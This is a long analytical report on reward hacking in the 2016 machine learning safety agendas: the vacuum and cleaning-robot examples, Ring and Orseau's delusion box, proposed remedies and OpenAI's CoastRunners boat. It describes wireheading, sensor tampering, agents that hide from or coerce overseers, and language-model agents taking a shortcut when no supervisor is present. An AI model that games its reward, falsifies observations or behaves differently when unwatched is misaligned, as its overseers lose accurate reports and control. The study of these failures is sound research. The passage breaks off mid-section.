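# Reward hacking as a present-day accident problem in the 2016 machine learning safety agendas

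## Reward functions, proxies and the safety debate before 2016

Reward hacking is a failure in which a machine learning system scores highly on the measure its designers gave it without doing what they wanted. The term covers small cases, such as a simulated boat that circles for points instead of finishing its race, and the feared case of a machine cleverer than its makers seizing control of its own score. Theorists of advanced AI had discussed the problem for years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) listed it among five practical research problems. The paper treated it as a source of accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system. Researchers could then study it in existing systems. A decade of experiments now bears on the separate question of whether such study helps with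 far more capable systems.

### Agents, rewards and proxies

An agent is a system that perceives an environment and chooses actions in it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, taken from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Engineers could train such a robot by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and shifts towards the actions that brought in more. The reward function is the rule that turns events into that number. The owner wants a clean floor, but that is hard to measure, so the engineers might reward the robot for the dirt it picks up. Dirt collected is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for what the designer wants.

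The amount of dirt collected is usually a good proxy for how clean the floor gets. But this robot can also empty its dirt container, and if it is trained to collect as much dirt as possible, it will dump its load on the carpet, vacuum it up and dump it again. This increases its reward without making the floor any cleaner. The behaviour is called reward hacking, or specification gaming by some writers, and it isn't a malfunction, because the robot does exactly what the reward function rewards. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises it strongly.

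Russell and his co-authors give the obvious fix, which is to reward the cleanliness of the floor. They also warn that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, and that nobody can prove a specification right, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. Where engineers cannot write a rule at all, they can train a reward model to predict how humans would judge a behaviour, and use that prediction, which is also a proxy, as the reward in training.

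Even with a well-chosen rule, the robot's reward is a number produced by a sensor and a program, and an agent able to alter either could collect full reward in a filthy room. This is wireheading, the form of reward hacking in which the agent tampers with the reward signal or the machinery that computes it. The word comes from neuroscience, where it refers to direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre, as Yampolskiy explains in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. Wireheading is usually harder for an agent than the dirt trick, which the vacuum cleaner can discover by trial and error, using an action its designers supplied. Tampering requires access to the machinery and, in most settings, some understanding of how it works.

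### The delusion box

That is one reason wireheading was mainly a theoretical subject before 2016. Ring and Orseau's 2011 conference paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave a simple model of it. They began with AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future utility. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel. Ring and Orseau built the means of doing so into the environment.

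They placed a box between the agent and the world, and every observation must pass through it. At each step, the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program to run. The program computes a function *d*, so when the world emits an observation *e*, the agent receives *d*(*e*). At the start, *d* leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can later replace it with any function, including one whose output doesn't depend on the world.

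For an RL agent the reward, a number between 0 and 1, is part of the observation. It can therefore program the box to report 1 for ever. The only thing that could hold it back is doubt about whether the box exists, and Ring and Orseau work out how much doubt that takes. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than *P* × 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, a figure that generously grants full reward in any world without a box. The first quantity exceeds the second once

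*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

An agent that expects 0.5 from ordinary work will switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of it, and one that expects 0.9 will do so by the time it is about 91 per cent sure. Doing well at the real task can delay the switch, but only a perfect score could prevent it.

The argument holds whatever the task is, because the agent's utility depends only on what it observes, so success and a report of success are worth the same to it. Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about an agent that judges from its observations whether it has met a goal, and about an agent that earns utility by predicting its next input, which would use the box to feed itself predictable inputs. Only an agent built to gain knowledge has reason to avoid constant use of the box, since the box would cut it off from what it has yet to learn.

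Ring and Orseau do not picture the deluded agent as harmless. In a second version of the model, they let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Under simplifying conditions, the optimal RL agent then behaves just like an agent whose sole aim is to survive, because it receives the full reward only as long as its program lasts. For the goal-seeking agent, they list hiding, negotiating with the environment and eliminating threats as some ways to reach a safe place to use the box.

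All of this concerns an agent that nobody can build. Ring and Orseau mostly offer "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) repeats the caution that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to believe in the delusion box, which leaves open how an ordinary learning system would come across one. Their paper also gives a much simpler example, in which a designer who wants a robot to explore rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon finds it turning in circles. They discuss the robot and the box in the same section, as shortcuts to high utility that the designer did not intend.

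Theorists had also begun to propose remedies. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) credit Bill Hibbard with the idea of defining utility over the state of the world instead of over the evidence about it. This requires someone to specify the utility function, which is hard for a goal as vague as making humans happy. Their own agent treats reward as evidence of what its principal values. It may take an action only if the reward it predicts matches the reward implied by its beliefs about those values. Corrupting the sensor fails this test because the agent would be certain of receiving the maximum reward but less certain that the resulting state deserved it. Everitt and Hutter prove that this restriction removes the incentive to wirehead in a setting with a single action and a single reward. They leave open how to give the agent suitable starting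 beliefs.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a toy software demo, later reduced the delusion box to one tile in a grid. An agent that visits the tile can set its reward to the largest feasible number, about 10<sup>16</sup>. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguished tampering with the reward program from tampering with the feedback that trains it, a distinction that matters for reward models.

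### Superintelligence and overpopulation on Mars

Until 2014, most of this argument took place in conference papers, edited volumes and a few journalistic books, as Brundage observed in a review of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the book that brought it to a wider public. Bostrom imagined a programmer who wants a future AI to promote a human value, such as happiness or justice, and has to turn that value into a utility function. He saw danger in a very capable agent pursuing a goal that someone had specified slightly wrong.

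One passage of the book, which circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being useful, such as by answering questions well and making money, and it becomes more satisfactory as its abilities improve. Eventually it can implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which meets the goal more fully and reliably. Bostrom also tells a longer story in which automated cars and weapons cause fewer accidents as they improve, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. He argues that this conclusion holds only for weak systems, and that no amount of data from them would reveal the point at which it fails.

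Critics objected that a machine that clever would surely know what its makers meant. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter, replies that it would know, and would still pursue the goal it had. The same page quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objected that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that people who expect otherwise project an aggressive male psychology onto machines. His point counts against stories of power-hungry robots, but does little against the story of the sponsor, where the trouble starts from an instruction. The timing in that story is more doubtful. Bostrom's scenario requires an AI that either becomes too strong to stop before anyone sees the electrodes coming, or hides the idea until it is strong enough.

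Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought the subject was premature. In an interview in circulation by February 2015 (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*), he said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become pressing in some later century, but for now, he said, "I don't know how to productively work on that." He worried more about jobs. He made the comparison again at a conference in March 2016, adding that he did not mind others forming committees on the question as long as he did not have to join one (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

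Ng's remarks about evil and sentience don't answer Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom's AI needs neither malice nor consciousness to use the electrodes. Ng's other argument, that human-level AI would require significantly different algorithms from those of 2015, is harder to dismiss. If he was right, it is hard to see what anyone could learn about the failures of human-level AI by experimenting with 2015 algorithms, and this counts against practical researchers at least as much as against philosophers.

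In *Transcript*, an interview she recorded for the Future of Life Institute that August, Conn (2016) described the same split at that year's White House meetings on AI. Speakers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then raised control, transparency and bias, which she considered long-term issues too. She replied to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars that overpopulation is already a problem on Earth, and that solving it here would save trouble later. Her argument holds only if the solution for Earth would also work on Mars.

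### Two lists

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had tried to accommodate both camps. Their article grew out of a 2015 conference and formed the basis of an open letter that thousands of people signed. They answered the complaint that advanced AI was too remote with an analogy to home insurance, which people sensibly buy although their houses will probably never burn down. The analogy justifies some spending but doesn't settle what to spend the money on, which was Ng's difficulty. To address that, they offered a short-term and a long-term list of research topics, which share four headings.

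| Heading | A short-term topic | A long-term topic |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (does the system meet its formal requirements?) | Proving properties of self-driving cars | Systems that repeatedly modify themselves |
| Validity (were those the right requirements?) | The vacuum cleaner that re-dumps its dirt | Agents that manipulate their reward signals |
| Security | Software flaws open to cyberattack | "Containers" for AI systems that may misbehave |
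| Control | Handing a vehicle back to its driver | Systems that would avoid being shut down |

Reward hacking appears under validity in both lists. In the long-term entry, Russell and colleagues predict that once RL systems become very capable and general, an effect like Goodhart's law will probably lead them to manipulate or directly control their rewards. They did see links between the lists. They expected validity failures to do more harm as systems grew more powerful, wanted guarantees for machine learning methods in both the short and long term, and suggested experiments on simple systems that show worrying subgoals such as gathering resources. But they did not present the vacuum cleaner as a simple case that researchers could study now to understand agents that seize their reward signal.

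### The continuity assumption

Olah announced the 2016 paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and asked for concerns grounded in real machine learning research. This approach needs no further argument for people concerned with the products of the next few years. Extending it to the kind of system Bostrom described requires the continuity assumption, which is that lessons from reward gaming in weak systems remain relevant to capable ones.

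The premise contains three claims. The first, "shared causes", is that gaming has the same general causes in weak and capable systems. The second, "transferable remedies", is that methods which reduce gaming in weak systems will also work in capable ones, perhaps after improvement. The third, "early sight", is that dangerous forms of gaming will first appear in mild forms that people can see and correct. This report separates the claims, though the 2016 agendas did not, because evidence for one may not bear on the others.

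In Everitt and Hutter's running example, a chess program receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent version tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one alters its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. Someone can accept that this program and the vacuum cleaner fail from the same general cause, a gap between the reward an agent collects and the result its designer wanted, and still reject the claim that designers will see the problem early, because the moderately intelligent version played chess and gave its designers nothing to correct.

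## Reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Amodei and colleagues built their paper around a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office with ordinary tools. They use it to illustrate five ways a machine learning system can go wrong, which they sort by where in the design process the mistake occurs.

Two of the five problems start from the wrong objective function, the formula that a system maximises (for an RL agent, its reward function). In "negative side effects", the designer rewards the robot only for moving a box across a room, so it knocks over a vase on the way. In reward hacking, a robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its vision so that it finds none. The other three problems can arise even when the designer has the right objective in mind. In "scalable oversight", checking the objective may take too much of the owner's time, since no owner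 wants to be asked about every sweet wrapper and phone the robot picks up. In the last two, the robot may go wrong while learning. It might push a wet mop into an electrical socket to see what happens ("safe exploration"), or clean an office with chemicals that suited a factory floor ("robustness to distributional shift").

This grouping affects which remedies could work. More experience would help the robot with the chemicals but not the one that disabled its vision, because maximising a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. If anything, a better learner is more likely to find the trick.

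### Why "accident"

The paper's fuller definition of an accident is a case in which a human designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built and deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Amodei and colleagues remark that this can happen in almost any branch of engineering. They distinguish accidents from security, where an adversary attacks a machine learning system, and abuse, where someone uses such a system to attack other people, and they leave those two topics to others.

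Reward hacking fits the definition of an accident because nobody intends harm and the fault lies in the design. To the agent, an exploit is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". The definition also requires harm, so a robot that hacks its reward by shutting its eyes in a laboratory, where this harms no one, has not caused an accident.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object to defining accidents by what the designer intended. They compared three of the 2016 paper's five problems with real failures, but not reward hacking. In one case, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to an inadequate safety culture. Raji and Dobbe also reject the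 assumption that designers mean well, since a company may knowingly choose an objective that benefits it but harms other people. If a video platform wants hours watched, rewards its recommender for them and gets them, no accident has happened under the 2016 definition, whatever the effect on viewers. This is a fair criticism of what the definition covers, but it doesn't challenge the 2016 paper's account of how reward hacking arises.

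### Six sources of gaming

Amodei and colleagues list six ways a loophole can arise in a reward. Some hacks belong under more than one.

The first is partially observed goals. RL researchers usually assume that an agent experiences its reward directly. But an office-cleaning robot has only an imperfect camera view of part of the room, so its designer rewards it for seeing few messes. The robot can then earn the reward either by cleaning or by turning off its camera. In theory, there is always a reward, written in terms of the robot's actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true objective. Roughly, it scores what the robot should believe about the office given everything it has seen and done. A robot that saw ten messes and then turned off its camera should still believe there are ten messes. But such a reward depends on long histories and is often too hard to use in practice.

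Complicated systems have more loopholes, just as long programs have more bugs. The paper's example is a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it and overwrites what is stored there. If the program that computes the reward contains such an error, an agent that finds the right input can give itself an enormous score. Amodei and colleagues cite a 2014 demonstration in Super Mario World to show that an agent could, in principle, run arbitrary code from inside a game.

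Other goals refer to abstract concepts that nobody can write down as a rule, so the designer may train a neural network to recognise them. Researchers had already found that slightly altering an image can make such a network misjudge it. When a network supplies the reward, an agent searching for high scores is also searching for inputs that the network overrates. The input has a great many dimensions, and the agent needs only one along which the scores become far too high.

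"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" next illustrates Goodhart's law with a cleaning robot. A designer notices that the robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for the amount of bleach it uses. The robot then pours bleach down the drain to earn more reward.

In a feedback loop, which the paper treats as a special case of Goodhart's law, a high score on a measure causes the score to rise further. For example, an advertising system judges how useful ads are by counting clicks, and shows the popular ones in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, so an ad that had a brief burst of popularity can become permanently dominant, and its click count is no longer a good measure of its usefulness.

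The last source, environmental embedding, makes wireheading possible because the machinery that computes the reward is part of the world the agent acts on. Amodei and colleagues consider wireheading a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid. They worry about it most when a human is part of the reward process, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

The evidence for the six sources is uneven. Feedback loops in ad placement came from working systems. So did a case the paper mentions outside the list, in which engineers used a genetic algorithm (a program that repeatedly varies designs and selects the best-scoring ones) to evolve a circuit that would keep time. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. The bleach and closed-eyes examples are invented, and the paper cites only theoretical work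 for wireheading, the source with the worst potential consequences.

### How present the problem was

Olah, announcing the paper, described all five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. The paper itself is less consistent. Amodei and colleagues say that in the relatively simple systems of the day the problems "may not occur", or that developers can correct them without much harm as they test and revise. A badly broken ad system, for instance, fails in testing or loses some revenue until someone replaces it. They then write, without giving a source, that modern RL agents "already do discover and exploit bugs in their environments", including glitches that let them win video games.

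These statements are compatible, since a glitch that wins a video game is harmless. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicts that dangerous hacking will come later, because an agent "may need to be quite sophisticated" to do it, and suggests that this might also explain why so few people had studied the subject. It expects the problem to become more severe as reward functions grow more complicated and agents act over longer timescales, and it expects greater autonomy to add to the danger. A speech recogniser that only outputs text can do little damage, whereas a factory controller can do harm before anyone can step in.

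Two remarks in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are hard to reconcile with the reassurance about testing and revising. The paper says that even in existing systems, these problems can require a lot of extra engineering and can often go undetected inside a larger system. Developers can only correct what they notice, so this counts against the claim that dangerous gaming will first appear in mild forms that people can see. The paper also says that an agent that has found an easy source of reward "won't be inclined to stop".

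"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls reward hacking a present-day problem only in the sense that it had begun to happen, it took up effort, and researchers could experiment on it. The paper does not claim that existing agents were causing serious harm this way. By September 2026, reward hacking was routine enough that Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, listed user ratings, benchmark scores and passing software tests among the proxies that modern systems learn to game.

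### Whose mistake is a bad reward?

Every hack described so far has an obvious patch, such as no longer rewarding bleach use or fixing the overflow. Amodei and colleagues consider the objection that reward hacking is therefore just a series of unrelated mistakes in choosing objectives, and not a subject for research. They reply that bad objectives may come from general causes, such as partially observed goals, which make it hard for anyone to choose a good one. If so, work on those causes would help across many tasks. They make a similar argument about side effects. A robot should avoid knocking over furniture whether it is painting or cleaning, so a method learned on one task might transfer to another.

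The reply is cautious ("may be", "if this is the case"). It seems to conflict with the paper's attribution of accidents to "poor design", though a design can be poor without the designer being incompetent if nobody knows how to make a better one. In the interview Conn recorded, Amodei compared the robot to a dishonest human cleaner who shoves the mess into a closet where the employer won't look. The employer isn't a fool for missing it, because no employer can check every closet, whoever the cleaner is.

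*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) similarly compares misaligned rewards to contracts that fail to cover everything the parties care about. Such gaps are normal even in contracts that competent people write. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of unexpected machine behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 of them are new first-hand accounts. The collection shows that competent designers can get a reward wrong, but not how often they do, because the cases were selected for being striking and not all of them concern loopholes.

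The objection still has some force. Amodei and colleagues concede in their conclusion that ad hoc fixes and case-by-case rules have handled many current safety problems, so their case for a general approach rests largely on what they expect from more autonomous systems. The causes in their reply are general across tasks and designers, but the first part of the continuity assumption, shared causes, is a claim about both weak and capable systems. A cause could be common to every cleaning robot of 2016 without being the main cause of trouble in a far more capable system.

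### Ten remedies

Amodei and colleagues call their proposals preliminary and say that a full solution "seems very difficult". Five of the ten change the reward.

- Adversarial reward functions. An ordinary reward function is a fixed target that can't respond when an agent games it. The authors suggest turning it into an agent of its own, which hunts for situations that the system rates highly and a human would rate low. This checker would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks.
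- Multiple rewards. The designer combines several proxies, or several physical copies of the same one, by taking their average or minimum, for example. Some bad behaviour may still fool all of them together.
- Reward capping. A ceiling on reward removes the attraction of unlikely strategies with huge payoffs. It does nothing about a robot that closes its eyes, and it is easy to set wrongly, since the ceiling may need to apply to the total and not to each step.
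- Reward pretraining. The designer trains the reward function in advance and then freezes it, so that the agent can't influence it. The frozen function can't learn from later experience either, and that may open other holes.
- Counterexample resistance. Where a neural network supplies the reward, existing methods for hardening networks against misleading inputs may help. They address only a subset of hacks.

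Three more proposals change what the agent considers or knows. Model lookahead rewards a planning agent for the future states it anticipates, so the designer can penalise a plan to overwrite the reward function before the agent carries it out. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compares this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug once addicted but doesn't want to become an addict. Adversarial blinding uses training techniques to keep the agent from understanding some part of its surroundings, such as how its reward arises. The paper states no specific limit for either method, but lookahead works only if the agent's model predicts the tampering, and blinding may hide information that the agent needs for its job. The third method, variable indifference, would have the agent optimise some variables and leave others alone, for instance pursuing reward without trying to manipulate people.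 The paper says the difficulty is making sure that the chosen variables are the ones people care about and not partially observed versions of them.

The remaining two proposals, careful engineering and trip wires, change the agent's surroundings. Careful engineering means formal verification, testing, and isolating the agent from its reward signal as a security engineer would isolate untrusted software. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says this probably won't catch every bug, but hopes it might produce a small, highly reliable "core" agent that keeps the rest of the agent behaving reasonably. Trip wires are weaknesses that developers introduce deliberately and monitor to see when an agent is willing to cheat. They detect the problem but don't solve it, and a sufficiently capable agent might recognise them.

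Two of these limits, those on adversarial reward functions and trip wires, grow more severe as the agent becomes more capable. This matters for the claim that remedies that work on weak systems will keep working on stronger ones.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the remedies differ. The cleaning robot has twenty steps in an office with ten messes. It loses 1 point per visible mess per step, and it needs two steps to clean up each mess. If it cleans honestly, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, 9 in each of the next two, and so on, which comes to

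2 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 110.

The robot scores −110 by cleaning and −200 by doing nothing, so the reward favours work over idleness. But if it closes its eyes before the first step, it sees no messes and scores 0. If it can also cover a mess with an opaque sheet in a single step, covering all ten gives a score of −(10 + 9 + … + 1) = −55.

| Reward rule | Cleans | Closes its eyes | Covers the messes |
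|---|---|---|---|
| Visible messes, as written | −110 | 0 | −55 |
| The same, with the total capped at −20 | −110 | −20 | −55 |
| Average of the robot's camera and a ceiling camera | −110 | −100 | −55 |
| Lower of the two cameras' totals | −110 | −200 | −55 |
| As written, less 6 points per step with eyes closed | −110 | −120 | −55 |
| Messes on the floor, visible or not | −110 | −200 | −200 |

Capping the reward fails at any ceiling. A lower ceiling reduces the robot's score for closing its eyes, but never below its score for cleaning honestly. With a ceiling of −110, all three strategies tie, and the robot has no reason to clean.

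Adding a second camera is one version of multiple rewards, and whether it helps depends on how the designer combines the two cameras' rewards. The ceiling camera sees all ten messes for all twenty steps, so its reward for the robot with closed eyes totals −200. If the designer takes the lower of the two totals, honest cleaning scores higher than closed eyes. If the designer takes the average, closed eyes still scores higher over twenty steps. The averaged penalty grows by 5 points a step, however, so honest cleaning would score higher if the job lasted more than twenty-two steps. Neither method solves the problem of the sheets, which fool both cameras. This is the correlated failure that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned about.

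The row with the 6-point penalty represents a successful adversarial reward function. The checker finds the dark camera, a human labels it as bad, and the designer adds a penalty. Any penalty above 5.5 points a step makes the dark camera the worse choice. The checker then has to find the sheets as well.

Several remedies don't change how the robot's behavior is scored. Careful engineering can confirm that the program counts visible messes correctly, but the correct count is zero when the robot's eyes are closed. An engineer could fix the eyes open, but the robot could still cover messes with sheets. Counterexample resistance doesn't help, because the network isn't making a mistake. The robot can't alter a pretrained reward function, but it still controls the function's input. Blinding the robot to how its reward is generated may keep it from working out that closing its eyes improves its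 score, but if it closes them by chance during training, it will still receive the 0. A trip wire only alerts people that the robot is exploiting its reward function.

Honest cleaning is the best of the three strategies only under the last rule. Model lookahead could supply that rule if the robot forecasts the state of the room and not just what its camera will see. Variable indifference could also supply it if the designer can isolate messes on the floor as the variable to optimise. Both approaches need a count of messes that the robot can't see. The designer based the reward on visible messes because that count wasn't available.

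Amodei and colleagues come closest to avoiding this problem in their discussion of scalable oversight. Suppose the robot's real reward comes from occasional thorough inspections by a person, and it uses signs that are easier to observe, such as visible dirt, only to predict what the inspections will find. As long as the inspector checks under the rug, hiding a mess there would make the prediction less accurate without improving the real reward, so the robot would have no reason to do it.

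### The proposed experiment

Since most work on reward hacking had been theoretical, Amodei and colleagues wanted experiments that would induce it and test remedies. They proposed more realistic versions of the delusion box, which let Ring and Orseau's agent falsify its own observations. Researchers can attach such a box to any RL environment, but Amodei and colleagues thought it more valuable to build environments where the means of self-deception are a natural part of the world. In a rich physics simulation, for example, an agent could distort what it sees by bending the light around it. They wanted a learning method that would produce agents able to pursue external goals across many such environments without deceiving themselves. Their discussion of oversight also sketches a simpler test, in which an agent learns Atari games mainly from the score on the screen and can change the displayed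 score without changing the real one.

These designs are suited to studying partially observed goals and environmental embedding. They would reveal little about the bleach and advertising examples, where the agent's observations are accurate but the measure itself is wrong.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran a small later version of the experiment on language models. In Tomato Watering, a grid environment dating from 2017, an agent should water tomato plants but can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The researchers recorded the reward that the agent observed and a hidden score for the real task. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 observed and 3.41 hidden, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.72 and 3.64, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both. Çağatan and Zhao call the gaps consistent with exploiting the observation channel, which does not show that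 the models meant to cheat. The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward rule, and the highest possible observed reward was about 55, so no model came close to exploiting the bucket fully. An anecdote in the collection by Dharna and colleagues seems closer to the natural delusion box that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described. In it, a system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success.

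Çağatan and Zhao used RL to train smaller models on Absent Supervisor, but not on Tomato Watering. Absent Supervisor is a grid with a shortcut that loses points only when a supervisor is present. After training, two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, and the third stalled. The models showed no comparable gap before training. In tests on smaller models, neither finer-grained feedback nor prompts that encouraged exploration stopped the agents from settling on the shortcut. Both are general adjustments to training, and neither is among the ten remedies proposed in 2016.

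## OpenAI's boat-racing agent

Six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", its first author, Dario Amodei, published a real case of reward hacking with Jack Clark, a colleague at the AI laboratory OpenAI. Their OpenAI post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (21 December 2016), concerns CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

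OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of how well RL systems played racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent it trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course in the normal way.

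The agent earned its score by hitting the targets, without tampering with the score or interfering with what it could see. The count of targets was accurate, but a high count no longer meant a good race. This is the same kind of failure as the robot that pours bleach down the drain.

Nobody could have detected the gaming from the score alone, because a score 20 per cent above human level would have looked like excellent racing in a table of benchmark results. The gaming was mild and easy to spot, as the early sight claim requires, but only for someone who watched the boat.

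### What one agent can show

Clark and Amodei do not name the learning algorithm or say how long training took, how many agents they trained, or how many people they compared the agents with. The words "on average" suggest that the agent played more than one game, but all the games could have come from a single training run.

This matters because training runs varied a great deal at the time. Irpan (2018) described training ten agents to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Seven succeeded and three failed. In a second CoastRunners run, the agent might have found a different loop, or none. The case shows that an agent trained on an ordinary game score can learn badly unintended behavior, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

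The boat's score rules out poor exploration as the explanation. Irpan thought reward hacking was the exception in RL, and that agents more often got stuck on a mediocre strategy because they had explored badly. One of his examples is a simulated two-legged robot, rewarded for its forward speed, that learned to flip over and travel on its back. Running would have earned it more reward, but it never learned how, so better exploration would have helped. The boat's loop already earned more than a normal race, so better exploration would have given the boat no reason to leave the lagoon, except perhaps to move to another where it could score higher.

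### Points per second

Clark and Amodei give no point values, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the boat takes 100 seconds to finish the course and earns 200 points from targets on the way. Finishing ends the episode (one complete play of the game). If the boat instead circles in the lagoon, it earns 3 points a second for as long as the episode lasts, so in a 100-second episode it earns 300 points, 100 more than by racing.

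The obvious patch is a bonus for finishing, but the size it needs to be depends on the length of the episode. In a 100-second episode, the boat has no time to both circle and race, so any bonus above 100 points makes racing the better choice. In a 1,000-second episode, circling earns 3,000 points, so the bonus must exceed 2,800 for racing at once to beat circling to the end. For an episode of *T* seconds, it must exceed 3*T* − 200.

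Even a bonus that large doesn't repair the reward, because the boat now has time to circle for 900 seconds and then finish.

| Strategy | 100 seconds, bonus of 101 | 1,000 seconds, bonus of 101 | 1,000 seconds, bonus of 2,801 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at once | 301 | 301 | 3,001 |
| Circle to the end | 300 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Circle for 900 seconds, then finish | no time | 3,001 | 5,701 |

A boat that collects 2,700 points in the lagoon before finishing gets the same bonus as one that races at once, so it scores 2,700 points more however large the fixed bonus is. Raising the bonus only strengthens the incentive to finish eventually.

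The designer could instead subtract points for every second that passes. If the penalty is more than 3 points a second and the finishing bonus stays above 100, racing at once is the best of these strategies however long the episode lasts. But that penalty is based on a loop worth 3 points a second. If the boat finds a loop worth 5 and the penalty is 4, it gains a point for every second it circles.

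"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that reward hacking would get worse as agents acted over longer timescales, and the example shows one way this can happen. A loophole that gives reward every second yields more in a longer episode, while a one-time bonus stays the same. The bonus of 101 would have passed every test on short episodes but fails on long ones, even though the agent is no more capable and the game is the same. The claim that remedies will transfer therefore has to hold for longer tasks as well as for more capable agents.

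### Demonstrations, feedback and common sense

Clark and Amodei suggest designing reward functions more carefully and pursuing three lines of research. They report no tests of these three approaches on CoastRunners.

Learning from demonstrations doesn't require anyone to write a reward. The agent imitates people playing the game, and since the vast majority of people try to complete the course, the agent would too. This would very probably have kept the boat out of the lagoon. However, an agent that only imitates has no incentive to find a better way to race than its demonstrators know.

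Human feedback could replace or supplement demonstrations, with people judging the quality of whole episodes or sharing control with the agent as it played. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. That is plausible here, since anyone could see that the boat wasn't racing. Feedback helps less when the judge can't tell good behaviour from bad, which soon became a problem in human-feedback experiments.

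The third suggestion is transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on some tasks to a new one. After training on many similar games, it might infer a "common sense" reward function for CoastRunners that prioritizes finishing, because that is usually the goal in racing games. Clark and Amodei think this is closer to how a person would approach the game.

They concede that the methods may have shortcomings. An agent that transfers what it learned from many racing games, where driving off the road carries a small penalty, might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little in a new setting with higher stakes. And if a neural network infers the reward, it may overrate some situations, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already warned. The learned reward would replace a proxy that is wrong in one place, but nobody would yet know where its own errors are.

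### An engineer's complaint

The post is mostly calm. Clark and Amodei call the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing in the context of a video game" and accept that imperfect proxies often work well, but they add that proxies sometimes lead to "undesired or even dangerous actions". Their broader complaint is that such behaviour violates the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable, which applies even when nobody gets hurt. They don't mention superintelligence or machines that resist correction. Since nothing the boat did was dangerous, they base their warning about danger on how common proxies are.

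Some of OpenAI's wording makes the case sound more dramatic than it was. The title places the faulty reward "in the wild", although OpenAI found it in its own benchmark. The introduction describes an agent that "subverts" its environment by putting reward above other measures of success, but this agent had no other measure. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, made a related point in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It said the CoastRunners agent could not have known that it was reward hacking, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played.

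Clark and Amodei ended the post by saying they expected Universe, the OpenAI software on which they had trained the agent, to help them discover and address new failures quickly. Just over a year later, Irpan wrote that, from what he had heard, Universe had been too difficult and not much had got done.

### How the story changed

Later writers altered the details, and some of the changes affect the lesson. Clark and Amodei mention only targets, but Irpan described a reward for hitting checkpoints and for collecting "powerups" that help the boat finish faster. He said the boat farmed the powerups.

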